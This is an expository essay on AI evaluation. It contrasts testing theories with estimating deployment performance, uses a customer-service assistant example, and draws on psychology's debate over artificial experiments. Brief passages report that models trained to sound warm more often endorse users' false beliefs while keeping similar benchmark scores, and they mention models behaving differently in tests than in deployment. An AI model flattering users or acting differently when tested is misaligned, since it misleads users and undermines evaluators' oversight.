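# Testing theories versus estimating real-world performance in AI evaluation

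## What a test score can be asked to show

AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence models. Researchers, companies and government institutes give a model tasks, record what it does, and draw conclusions about what it can do, how it works, or how it will behave once people use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base their decisions about releasing models partly on these tests.

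Most of these tests are artificial. Test designers wrote the tasks or used ones that were available, and the mix of tasks doesn't match what users would bring. Whether this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. The psychologist Douglas Mook made this point about laboratory experiments in 1983, when he distinguished showing that something can happen from estimating how often it does. For AI models, the question is which conclusions require test items that mirror real use.

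### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark measures AI models with a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, and a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the AI models that read and write text. It treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right.

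Conversations take more work to score. *τ²-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for customer-service agents, and its airline policy has the kind of detail found in real ones. An agent may give a certificate worth $100 per passenger to an eligible customer who complains about a cancelled flight, but it must not bring up compensation unless the customer asks. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes each item as having a written policy, tools for reading and changing records, a customer played by another language model, and a correct solution.

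*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses 50 of the airline items and their scoring rule. A program carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the reservations database. The agent passes if its own copy ends in exactly the same state as this one and it has told the customer every fact the item requires. A language model also judges whether the agent kept to the policy, but that judgement doesn't affect the score. So an agent could break the policy by wrongly offering a customer compensation, and still pass if the customer declined it.

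Suppose a company selling household goods online in several countries builds an assistant to answer customers' questions, and tests it on 500 items. Staff wrote some of the items and took the rest from an old training manual for human agents. Each item contains a customer's message, the order record and the company's policy text, and a grader marks the reply right or wrong. The assistant gets 485 items right, or 97%. A rival model gets 475 right on the same items. The assistant's correct replies include one to a refund dispute in Portuguese. Most of its 15 failures involve rules that differ from those of other shops. For example, the policy gives customers 14 days to return a lamp, but the assistant tells them 30.

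### From test items to real customers

Deployment is the use of a model by real users or organisations, outside tests. It can differ from a test in several ways at once. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content that goes into the model, the task it performs, and the context of the exchange. The company's customers will misspell things and put two complaints in one message (content). They will argue back, whereas a test item ends after one reply (task). They will also reach the assistant through a chat window that adds its own software around the model (context).

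Context alone can change a score. Testers normally send their questions through an API, a connection meant for programs, while the public uses a chat page. Wang and colleagues asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions from nine benchmarks by both routes, within seconds of each other, with memory and personalisation switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. That explanation hardly helps someone who wants to know how accurate the product is, because a drop of 3.4 points would more than double the assistant's 3% error rate.

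Other differences barely show in the score. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models received extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

To estimate performance in deployment from a test score, one needs to know which cases the estimate is supposed to cover. Statisticians call all such cases the population. The company's population might be every question that customers put to the assistant in its first year. Many of those questions might be about late parcels, fewer about refunds and a handful in Portuguese. The deployment distribution is the share of each kind of situation in this mix. In a representative sample, each kind appears in proportion to its share in deployment,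 or has a known weight that corrects for the difference. The usual way to get such a sample is to choose cases at random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) relies on a probability sample, in which every case in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The company's 500 items are a convenience sample, meaning that they were chosen because they were easy to get and have no known relation to the deployment distribution. Adding another 5,000 items from the same manual would not fix this, because they would also reflect what its authors thought worth teaching. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) also warns that a benchmark made of convenient, clean or popular cases may leave out rare events with serious consequences.

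Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, which means using items that are easy to obtain. Another 27.0% used it in part, while 17.1% chose at least some items at random. They illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME results would not predict how well it handles large numbers. Random sampling can also mislead if testers draw from the wrong collection, because the sample represents only that collection.

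*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) calls data from the intended deployment population, such as real customer conversations, the best there is. It adds that such data are generally hard to get until the system is in use. Our company has none, because no customer has used its assistant yet. It could use old conversations between customers and its human staff, though people may well ask a machine different questions. Real conversations aren't automatically a representative sample, either. Those that reach a human reviewer were often picked out because of a complaint or a warning flag, so they are a poor guide to the conversations nobody complained about.

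The same score can therefore describe performance on more than one population of questions. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, separates two readings. It introduces a longer publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider universe of similar questions, and it is less certain because the 500 items are only one of many possible samples. For the company, similar questions are roughly those that the same staff might have written from the same manual on another day, not the ones customers send in about their lamps. Applying the score to customers' questions takes a further argument.

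### Kinds of validity

Validity is the general word for how well evidence supports a conclusion, and researchers divide it up by what can go wrong.

Internal validity is the degree to which a difference in results comes from what the testers meant to compare. If the rival model had received a shortened copy of the policy text, the missing pages alone might explain its ten extra errors.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for settings, subjects and materials other than those studied. For the company's purposes, the 97% result is externally valid if the assistant does about as well during the Christmas rush, or in a country whose customers ask about different things.

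Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property the testers say it measures. An item meant to measure whether the assistant follows the policy has low construct validity if the assistant can pass by knowing what shops usually do.

Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the situations that the testers want to learn about, though usage varies. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* defines it by how far conclusions generalise to the real world, which makes it nearly a synonym of external validity. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, ask only whether the measurement setting approximates deployment. Resemblance seems the more useful meaning because it leaves open whether results from a test that looks nothing like real use can still hold there.

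None of these is a fixed property of a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The paper gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that the model can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because that claim goes much further beyond what the test measured.

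### Four claims from one result

The company's managers look at the 485 correct answers out of 500, and at the two models side by side, and between them they come away with four claims:

- The assistant can handle a refund dispute in Portuguese.
- It fails because it matches patterns from its training data and does not follow the policy text.
- It beats the rival model.
- It gives a wrong answer to 3% of customers.

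The claim about Portuguese is an existence claim, meaning that a model can do something under at least one set of conditions. A single properly graded success supports it, regardless of how many customers write in Portuguese. The gap between languages can be smaller when testing whether a model can do a task than when testing whether it does so every time. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which compares AI agents in English and ten other languages, Claude 4.7 Opus did 14.0 points worse outside English on a single attempt. The gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) measures how usual success is in Portuguese. Over 4,500 calls in several languages, with five configurations of voice agent, task completion in Brazilian Portuguese stayed within 3.2 points of English. This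 is much more evidence than an existence claim needs, although the callers were simulated.

"It fails because it matches patterns" is an explanation, and checking it requires a theory test, an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results. The 500 items were not built for that. The 15 failures fit the idea that the assistant repeats what most shops do, but they would also fit the idea that it overlooks exceptions buried deep in a long document. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the general point with an example from law. A high score on legal questions may reflect legal reasoning, or it may reflect recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. Both explanations can predict the same answers on every test item but different answers on the next request, and adding more items written by the same rule may never distinguish them.

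An unusual test item would help the company tell the explanations apart. Testers could move the rule about lamps to the top of the policy, where the assistant is unlikely to overlook it, and change the limit to 11 days. If the assistant still answers 30, that would be evidence against the buried-exception explanation. Perhaps no shop has an 11-day limit, which is an advantage for this purpose.

A ranking claim states that one model is better than another at some kind of task. Counting correct answers is enough to show that the assistant leads by ten on these 500 items, but the claim that it is "better at answering customers" also covers questions outside the test. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on the fixed questions need not show a lead on others like them. The lead may even disappear when the models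 receive the same questions through a different interface. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Wang and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but behind it by 88.3% to 89.0% on the chat page. Still, a ranking depends less on the choice of items than an exact figure does. If the items are all too hard, both models could get the wrong score and still be in the right order.

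The statement about 3% of customers is a rate claim, a claim about how often a behaviour or success occurs in deployment. It explicitly describes a population. The company has counted 15 items out of 500, and to apply that result to customers it must assume that the items represent customers' questions in the right proportions. It must also decide what counts as a wrong answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information, broken policy, unfinished transactions and misread intentions among the typical failures in customer service, and a grader who counts only incorrect information will report a lower rate than one who counts all four.

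An error rate depends on whether it is measured per answer or per customer. If each customer asked five questions and each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 14% of customers would get at least one wrong answer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask which safety claims still hold if a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. Claims that a behaviour exists still hold, but only for the conditions the testers observed. Claims about prevalence, their word for how common a behaviour is, lose support.

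Only the rate claim is plainly about a population of real cases, but the other three may be about one too. A manager who hears that the assistant "can handle" Portuguese disputes may assume it will handle most of them. The company cares about an explanation of 15 failures mainly if it also covers next year's failures, and a company that compares two models is usually about to choose one for its own customers.

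## The psychologists' defence of artificial experiments

Psychologists argued about unrealistic tests long before anyone tested language models, and some of the sharpest exchanges were about memory research. In a typical experiment, people studied a list of words in a quiet room and later recalled as many as they could. Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, attacked this tradition in a talk at a 1978 conference on practical aspects of memory. He argued that laboratory work had produced few new discoveries and had neglected the questions that matter in practice. Its settings and materials were very different from those of everyday remembering.

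Neisser wanted research to have ecological validity, meaning that a theory or finding had to bear on what people do in real situations that matter in their culture, and not just resemble everyday life. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, traces the criticism of artificial experiments to the assumption that laboratory observations have to imitate everyday life. Critics also complained that laboratory results don't predict what people do outside the laboratory. This complaint is more serious, because the lack of resemblance would hardly matter if the predictions came true.

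Banaji and Crowder (1989) answered Neisser in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* with a parody in which a famous scholar scolds chemists for hardly ever studying anything interesting or socially significant. They asked readers to imagine physics without vacuums, or astronomy with only the naked eye. This comparison is a fair defence of artificial methods in general, since physicists use vacuums to isolate principles that also hold in everyday conditions. But memory researchers still have to show that word lists isolate comparable principles.

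### Mook's four cases

Mook had met the charge more directly in 1983, in a paper called "In Defense of External Invalidity". The critics took every experiment for an attempt to generalise, in which the participants stand for people at large and the laboratory stands for daily life. Mook replied that researchers often have no such generalisation in mind. He described four cases in which an artificial setting is acceptable, or even better than a natural one:

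- Researchers want to know whether something can happen, and leave aside whether it typically does.
- A theory implies that something ought to happen in the laboratory, and researchers check whether it does.
- Researchers show how powerful an effect is by producing it under unnatural conditions that ought to prevent it.
- Researchers create conditions that have no counterpart in real life at all.

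In a famous experiment on social pressure, Solomon Asch put people in a group whose other members gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines, to see whether they would go along. In another, Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Brauer and Kennedy (2023), in *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur*, point out that people rarely face either situation in daily life. Asch and Milgram wanted to know whether fairly minor social pressure can have serious effects on behaviour, and they found that it can.

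In 1968, Dallett and Wilcox tested the idea that memory works better in the surroundings where the learning took place. They had some people study word lists with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. The box had no counterpart in ordinary life, but it made the surroundings about as distinctive as they could be. People recalled the most when they studied and recalled under the same conditions, either both times in the box or both times out of it. Godden and Baddeley found the same pattern in 1975 with scuba divers, who recalled lists better where they had studied them, whether under water or on land.

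The argument from unnatural conditions needs more care than the others, because it works only if the researcher knows whether the artificial setting makes the effect harder or easier to produce. In Asch's line experiments the right answer was obvious, so if people conform even there, they will probably also conform on questions where they are unsure. But some participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly, which makes the effect easier to produce in the laboratory. An experimenter who hasn't ruled this out can't claim that the effect appeared under conditions that made it less likely.

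### Cloth and wire mothers

Mook's best-known example is the work of Harry Harlow, who raised infant rhesus monkeys with artificial mothers at the University of Wisconsin in the 1950s. Some of these mothers were bare wire and others were covered in soft terry cloth. Many psychologists then believed that an infant comes to love its mother for herself because she feeds it and it associates her with relief from hunger.

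Harlow could separate two things that a real mother always combines. In the condition that mattered most, the wire mother held the bottle and the cloth mother gave no milk. The infants spent their time clinging to the cloth mother. The argument against the hunger theory then takes three steps:

1. If feeding explains attachment, infants will attach themselves to the mother that feeds them.
2. The wire mother fed them, and they attached themselves to the cloth one.
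3. So feeding does not explain attachment.

Harlow's monkeys were a poor sample of monkeys in general. They grew up in cages without their mothers and were given a choice between wire and terry cloth that wild monkeys never face. But none of the three steps requires a representative sample, because none of them is about how monkeys in general live. A study of wild monkeys would have been worse for the purpose, because a wild mother provides both milk and softness, so both explanations predict the same clinging.

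The first step does assume, though, that the hunger theory applies to infants raised in a laboratory. If isolation had damaged the monkeys so badly that they formed attachments by some abnormal process, a defender of the theory could dismiss the result. As Highhouse (2009) puts it in *Designing Experiments That Generalize*, any sample within the theory's domain is relevant. This requirement is much easier to meet than the requirement that a sample represent a population.

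People drew more from the experiments than the refutation of one theory. According to *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, a page on the University of Oregon's website, Harlow repeatedly compared the monkeys to children, and press reports treated the findings as major statements about human love and development. The refutation does extend to humans if the hunger theory was supposed to cover all infant primates, because one clear exception disproves a universal claim. But the experiments couldn't show how much softness matters to a human child compared with food or a familiar voice.

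### Which way the prediction runs

Neisser's critics and defenders were partly talking about different kinds of prediction. A pollster uses a sample to make predictions about a country. Harlow used a theory to predict what would happen in a cage. As Mook wrote of such experiments, "Prediction goes the other way." If the prediction fails, that counts against the theory, but the experimenter has made no forecast about the world outside the laboratory.

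Mook contrasted this with what he called the agricultural model. According to Chow, early agricultural researchers typically asked whether a certain fertiliser gave a better yield. They spread it on test plots and compared the harvests. Farmers would buy the same fertiliser and use the results to guide their farming, so the soil and seeds on the plots had to represent the farmers' own. A result on clay might not hold on sand. The household-goods company is in the farmer's position when it asks how many of its customers will get a wrong answer.

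Harlow gave infant monkeys terry-cloth mothers to separate comfort from food, and he could have used sheepskin if it had served that purpose better. According to Highhouse, experimenters rarely use the actual treatment they care about, but evaluating a training course is an exception because the organisation wants to know how much that particular course improves performance. Estimating the size of an effect from a single experiment requires realism.

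Suppose a course raises new employees' scores by 10 points and experienced employees' scores by 2. A trial with equal numbers of each finds an average gain of 6 points. In a firm where only one employee in ten is new, the average gain will be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. The trial correctly showed that the course helps, and its measurements were accurate, but its average is more than double the firm's because the firm has a smaller share of new employees.

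In *Designing Research for Application* (1981), Calder, Phillips and Tybout made a similar distinction in consumer research between applying an effect and applying a theory. A soap maker applies an effect when it finds that an advertisement raises sales by 4% in a test panel and expects the same rise across the country. For that, the panel has to resemble the country's shoppers. The soap maker applies a theory when it learns from experiments on students that people discount praise from paid speakers, and writes a different advertisement as a result. The students don't have to resemble shoppers for the theory test to be worthwhile, but the firm still has to try out the new advertisement to find out how much it raises sales.

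### When imitation makes a test worse

Chow thought Mook had inadvertently conceded too much by arguing that experimenters can do without realism when they don't mean to generalise. This makes artificiality sound like a sometimes forgivable fault, but in Chow's view an artificial observation may be exactly what a theory test needs.

He illustrates this with a wet freeway. Someone who finds it wet concludes that it rained, but a cleaning crew could also have washed it. Feeling the top leaves of a ten-metre tree beside the road is a better test than looking at the streets in a nearby town. Rain would have wetted the leaves and a crew probably would not have, whereas a crew could have washed the streets too. Yet the streets resemble the freeway far more closely than the leaves do, so by Neisser's standard they would be the better evidence.

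Wet leaves are stronger evidence of rain than wet streets. The strength of an observation as evidence for one explanation over another is the ratio of its probability under the first to its probability under the second. Suppose the streets had a 95% chance of being wet if it rained and a 50% chance if a crew was at work. Wet streets would then favour rain by 1.9 to 1. If the leaves had a 95% chance of being wet after rain and a 5% chance after washing, wet leaves would favour rain by 19 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should be about 66% confident of rain after finding the streets wet, or 95% confident after finding the leaves wet instead.

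Chow gives a general reason for the difference. Both theories already fit the original phenomenon, since they were invented to explain it, and the more closely a new observation resembles that phenomenon, the more likely both are to fit it too. This is a good rule of thumb, but an observation is useful only if the theories make different predictions about it, not merely because it is unlike the phenomenon. The colour of the road signs is unlike a wet road, but it doesn't help to decide between the theories. Experimenters often have to go some way from ordinary life to find an observation that does.

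In Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s, people memorised one, two or four digits, then saw a single digit and indicated as fast as they could whether it was in the set. Chow sets out three explanations of how they might search their memory. They might check all the digits at once, check them one by one and stop at a match, or check them one by one and continue to the end even after finding a match.

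These explanations predict different patterns of reaction time. Suppose each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. Someone searching one by one for a digit that isn't in the set has to compare it with every digit in the set. When the digit is in the set and the search stops at a match, the average number of comparisons is (n + 1)/2 for a set of n digits, so it rises from 1 to 2.5 as the set grows from one digit to four.

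| Explanation | Extra time for four digits instead of one, digit absent | Extra time for four digits instead of one, digit present |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| One by one, stopping at a match | 120 ms | 60 ms |
| One by one, always to the end | 120 ms | 120 ms |

Sternberg's participants slowed down by about the same amount for each extra digit in the memorised set, whether or not the test digit was in it, which fits a search that always runs to the end. Few people would have guessed this from their own experience, and watching people look for their keys would never have revealed it. The artificial task was useful because it turned a difference between unobservable mental processes into a difference of some milliseconds in response time.

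The logic is Karl Popper's. If a theory implies an observation and that observation fails to appear, the theory is false. Chow adds that a theory which passes is "probably true", which goes too far, because passing doesn't rule out other explanations that predict the same pattern, including those nobody has thought of yet. A failed test doesn't always refute the theory either. Chow acknowledges in a note that the leaves might have dried faster than the road in a high wind, so the test also depends on assumptions about wind and leaves.

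Chow's *In Defense of Experimental Data in a Relativistic Milieu* goes further and argues that researchers can obtain unambiguous support for a theory only in artificial settings. Astronomy is a counterexample. Astronomers used a natural event, the solar eclipse of 1919, to test Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. The advantage of a laboratory is that researchers can create the conditions that distinguish two explanations, which occur naturally only sometimes, instead of waiting for them.

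### What the participants think they are doing

Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argue that the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions matters much more for generalising than surface realism does. They draw on aggression research, including the "weapons effect", the finding that the mere presence of a weapon can make people more aggressive.

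In a typical laboratory study of aggression, a participant sends blasts of unpleasant noise to someone he believes is in another room. This looks nothing like a fight outside a bar, but if the participant is angry and wants the noise to hurt, the experimenter has captured something that also happens in the fight. Making the laboratory more realistic would not help if the participant thinks of the noise as harmless feedback.

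Milgram's experiment shows how much can depend on what participants think they are doing. Participants, acting as teachers, pressed a key to punish a learner for mistakes. Chow notes that Milgram regarded each press as harming the learner, while a participant who believed the cover story could regard it as helping him learn. So it is unclear whether people obeyed because they gave in to pressure or because they thought they were doing some good. Drawing participants at random from the whole population would not have resolved this. Berkowitz and Donnerstein add that whether a given laboratory result holds outside the laboratory is an empirical question, and psychologists have since compared many laboratory results with field results.

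### Does a theory need a sample of materials?

Some critics accepted that theory tests differ from forecasts but still thought the defence excused experimenters too easily. John Lynch argued in *On the External Validity of Experiments in Consumer Research* that external validity matters in theory tests too. The objection has some force. If a theory of advertising holds for students but the effect reverses for pensioners, the theory is either false for pensioners or missing a factor that differs between the groups, and a theorist should want to know which.

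Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, replied that external validity is about whether research can be applied, and that other forms of validity matter more when the aim is to test a theory. They also proposed an approach that would put external validity on a par with construct validity and the other validity questions in a theory test, so the two sides may have disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. In the advertising example, a representative sample might not help, because with equal numbers of students and pensioners the two opposite effects could average to zero. The theorist needs an experiment that compares the groups, with enough people in each, whatever their shares of the population.

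Tal Yarkoni's "The Generalizability Crisis" (2022) takes the objection further. Psychologists usually state their conclusions in general terms. For example, they write that hard-to-pronounce names seem dangerous, and rarely limit the claim to the five names they tested. In doing so they assume that their materials are a fair sample of some larger class, whether or not they thought about sampling. They make the same assumption about the tasks, instructions, experimenters and research sites. Yarkoni wants researchers to treat all of these as samples in their statistics, as they already treat participants.

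Brauer and Kennedy describe a case that supports his view. In 2009 Song and Schwarz tested the idea that people see less risk in things that are easy to process mentally. They invented names for food additives and used a pilot study to pick five that were easy to pronounce and five that were hard. Participants rated the additives with hard names as more harmful. A second study with the same ten names gave the same result, and in a third, participants rated amusement-park rides with hard names as more adventurous.

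Bahník and Vranka repeated the work in 2017. They got the original result with the original ten names, but the relation between pronunciation and perceived harm disappeared when they used 50 new names generated by a standard procedure. They also found no effect of pronunciation when they asked about criminals, cities in war-stricken Syria and Turkish beach resorts.

The statistics explain how a finding can be so solid and so narrow at once. Every name has quirks that have nothing to do with pronunciation; one may happen to sound like a poison. The difference between the average ratings of the two groups of names is therefore a sum of three parts:

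observed difference = effect of pronunciation + difference in average quirks + noise from the raters

Adding more raters reduces only the noise. If the names' quirks have a standard deviation of σ and each group contains five names, the difference between the groups' average quirks has a variance of σ²/5 + σ²/5. If σ is one point on the rating scale, the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.63 points. Two groups of five names will often differ by that much even if pronunciation has no effect, however many raters there are. Brauer and Kennedy estimate that Song and Schwarz's design, with 10 names and 20 participants, had a false-positive rate of about 30% for any claim beyond those ten names, compared with the usual target of 5%.

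Researchers who use a narrow range of materials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Highhouse describes the "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details weaken a prediction that people make from relevant ones. People who are told a student's test score predict his grades accordingly, but they make a less extreme prediction if they also learn that he enjoys houseplants. Peters and Rothbart found in 2000 that this effect depended on the details being unusual. When the details were more typical, they usually made predictions more extreme. Highhouse suggests that psychologists may have had the direction wrong for nearly 20 years because nobody had sampled the details properly.

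He is equally critical of a study of how workers react to help they didn't ask for. The researchers hired real temporary workers and set up a convincing office with desks, telephones and filing cabinets, but the same woman offered the help every time. The workers may have been reacting to something about her, such as a condescending voice, and the realistic office couldn't rule that out. Using several helpers in a bare room would have supported a more general conclusion.

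Mook's defenders have two replies to Yarkoni. One, from Chow, is that we should doubt how widely a theory applies only when we have a theoretical reason to, and then test that doubt with a new experiment, which may be quite unlike the original. This seems too relaxed, because Song and Schwarz's ten names turned out to be special even though nobody had a theory about why they should be.

The better reply is that refuting a general claim takes less evidence than establishing one. One well-understood exception defeats "attachment always depends on feeding", but ten names cannot establish that hard names seem dangerous. Yarkoni is right about the positive claim, but it requires only a sample from the class that the theory mentions, which here is hard and easy names. Bahník and Vranka didn't need to find out how often shoppers come across each name. Egon Brunswik, who complained in the 1940s that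 psychologists sampled people but not situations, also wanted to know how common the members of a class are in daily life.

### Naming the cause and its conditions

Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, criticise a movement in the social sciences that relies on randomised trials and similar designs to establish causes and concentrates on internal validity. They argue that a trial alone, however well run, never supports a general causal claim.

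They invent a research team that sends reminder postcards to people called for jury service in Riverside County, California. Half of the cards also warn of fines or imprisonment, and turnout among those who receive the warning is 10% higher. The team concludes that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". It repeats the trial in more affluent Orange County and finds no effect.

A general causal claim has the form "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions. Esterling and colleagues list four ways such a claim can be false. The cause may be something other than α, for example if people responded to the length of the warning and not its content. The outcome may be something other than β, for example if clerks recorded excused absences as attendance. There may be no causal relation, because chance put the willing jurors in one group. Or the relation may not hold in γ. Randomisation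 addresses only the third problem. An experimental treatment always combines several features, such as a postcard's message, length and tone, and the experimenter has to use outside knowledge to argue which of them caused the effect.

All of this applies to Harlow's experiment. Cloth is softer than bare wire, but it also holds heat better, so the infants may have wanted warmth. That would undermine the claim that soft contact creates attachment, but it would not affect the refutation of the hunger theory, which predicted that they would choose the mother with the bottle. The refutation does need a correct description of the outcome. If the infants clung to the cloth merely to sleep, and their clinging had nothing to do with attachment, the third step of the argument would fail.

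Esterling and colleagues also reject a common defence of results that don't generalise, which is that the researchers only meant to describe one place at one time. They call this the "historicist's refuge" and object that such researchers don't understand even their own result, because they can't tell which local conditions it depended on. Mook doesn't need this defence, because he can admit that the cages were peculiar and still learn something general from them, namely that a general theory is false.

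Part of the disagreement is about what "external validity" means. For Esterling and colleagues, a claim has external validity when it correctly specifies the conditions under which it holds, even if these are very narrow. So a carefully limited claim about caged infant monkeys can be externally valid. Mook used the term in its usual sense, to mean that results also hold elsewhere, and he was prepared to do without that.

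### What Mook concedes about frequency

Mook writes that artificial findings are interesting "because they show what can occur, even if it rarely does". This concedes that the experimenter cannot infer from such a finding how often the effect occurs, which might be every day or once in a century.

A percentage from an artificial experiment is easy to mistake for an estimate of real-world behaviour. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65%) went on to the highest shock. That rate applies to Milgram's laboratory, his script and the people who answered his advertisement. It doesn't show that 65% of people would obey a cruel order at work, or that someone would carry out 65% of cruel orders. Mook's defence covers the claim that ordinary people can go that far. Using the percentage outside the laboratory follows the agricultural model, which requires representative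 conditions.

Brauer and Kennedy quote Mook's remark that research findings are ultimately of interest because "they help us understand everyday life". He thought that this understanding often comes through a theory. In a 1989 chapter, *The myth of external validity*, he welcomed the new research on everyday memory, which had opened up subjects such as prospective memory (remembering to do things in the future). But he worried that real-world relevance was becoming an orthodoxy. Experimenters were being told that their work had to generalise to real life, and that part of its value lay in how much of the variation in behaviour their manipulations accounted for.

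The amount of variation a factor accounts for is a poor guide to its importance in a theory, because that amount depends on how much the factor happens to vary. Oxygen accounts for none of the differences in how matches burn in the same room, though none of them would burn without it. To find out what oxygen does, a chemist would have to remove it, which would create highly unusual conditions.

Brauer and Kennedy, writing 34 years later, have the opposite worry. They accept Mook's distinction but think that social psychologists do almost only one of the two kinds of research, repeatedly showing that effects "can be made to occur". They compare this with drug research, where more than 99% of the molecules that show promise under special conditions prove useless in more complex tests. Psychologists, they argue, rarely go on to the equivalent of those later tests. When Campbell and Brauer looked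 for randomised studies of prejudice reduction that measured consequential outcomes at least a month later, they found barely a handful.

Mook's critics accept that artificial experiments can show what is possible. For example, someone who wants to know whether a hand saw can fell a thick tree should give the sharpest saw to a strong and experienced logger. But they object that most theories in social psychology are supposed to explain how people think and behave in everyday life. Such a theory implies that its mechanism plays a part in everyday life, and a demonstration under ideal conditions doesn't test whether it does. Mook could agree, since he never claimed that one kind of experiment tests everything a theory implies.

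Brauer and Kennedy note that even a field experiment may show only that an effect can occur under a limited set of circumstances, while a series of laboratory experiments with varied people, materials and tasks can show that the effect doesn't depend on special circumstances. They suggest estimating how common the right circumstances are by asking people how often in the last five years they have been in a situation psychologically comparable to the one in the experiment.

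## Existence claims: showing that a model can do something

For an AI model, Mook's first case becomes the claim that the model does X under at least one set of conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the tools, the computing time and the number of attempts. A single success proves the claim, however often the model fails under other conditions.

The tester therefore doesn't need a sample, and choosing items at random would be a poor method. To find out whether a model can do something at all, the tester should look where success is most likely. The main task is then to make sure that the success is real.

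### A proof checked by computer

Some very clean recent examples come from mathematics. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has 6 sides, 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a single polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions bounds the diameter of every polytope. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written disproof. Mathematicians had tried to settle the question in a joint online project in 2010 (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

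The disproof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts reports believing the result because of the Lean version, without having looked at the proof.

The proof is equally good evidence regardless of how the problem was chosen, how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how many times it failed before finding this proof. But a Lean check can't show who found a proof, so the claim about the model also rests on OpenAI's account that its AI produced it.

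The disproof is itself an existence claim, and it shows that the conjecture is false even though its examples are extremely unrepresentative. An AI that Huiberts consulted put the smallest of these polytopes in a dimension of 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup>. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems that moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts expects the disproof to have little practical effect, partly because real software uses tricks that the mathematical model leaves out.

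### How a success can mislead

Most successes are harder to verify than a Lean proof, partly because the model may have seen the answer in training. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, notes that models can memorise particular examples without acquiring the reasoning needed to do the task reliably. Researchers can address this by testing models on new items. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how well models predict the last word of a sentence. Because their first set of sentences had been public since 2018, they added 222 items from news articles published in one week of March 2023, which the models were very unlikely to have seen. Open problems are better still, because there is no answer to memorise.

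A model can succeed by luck when there are few possible answers. If it guesses blindly among four options, it is right 25% of the time, and in ten independent tries at the same question it picks the right option at least once 94% of the time. Testers can calculate how often blind guessing would succeed in a given number of tries, or set tasks where it would almost never succeed, such as writing a long proof.

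A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. When asked how many animals of each kind Noah took on the Ark, a model may answer "two" from knowledge of the story or from a learned link between arks, animals and the number two. Researchers can control for this by changing a detail so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that early or smaller language models often answered "two" when the question named Moses instead of Noah. This makes the shortcut more plausible but doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge, because many people who know the story make the same mistake.

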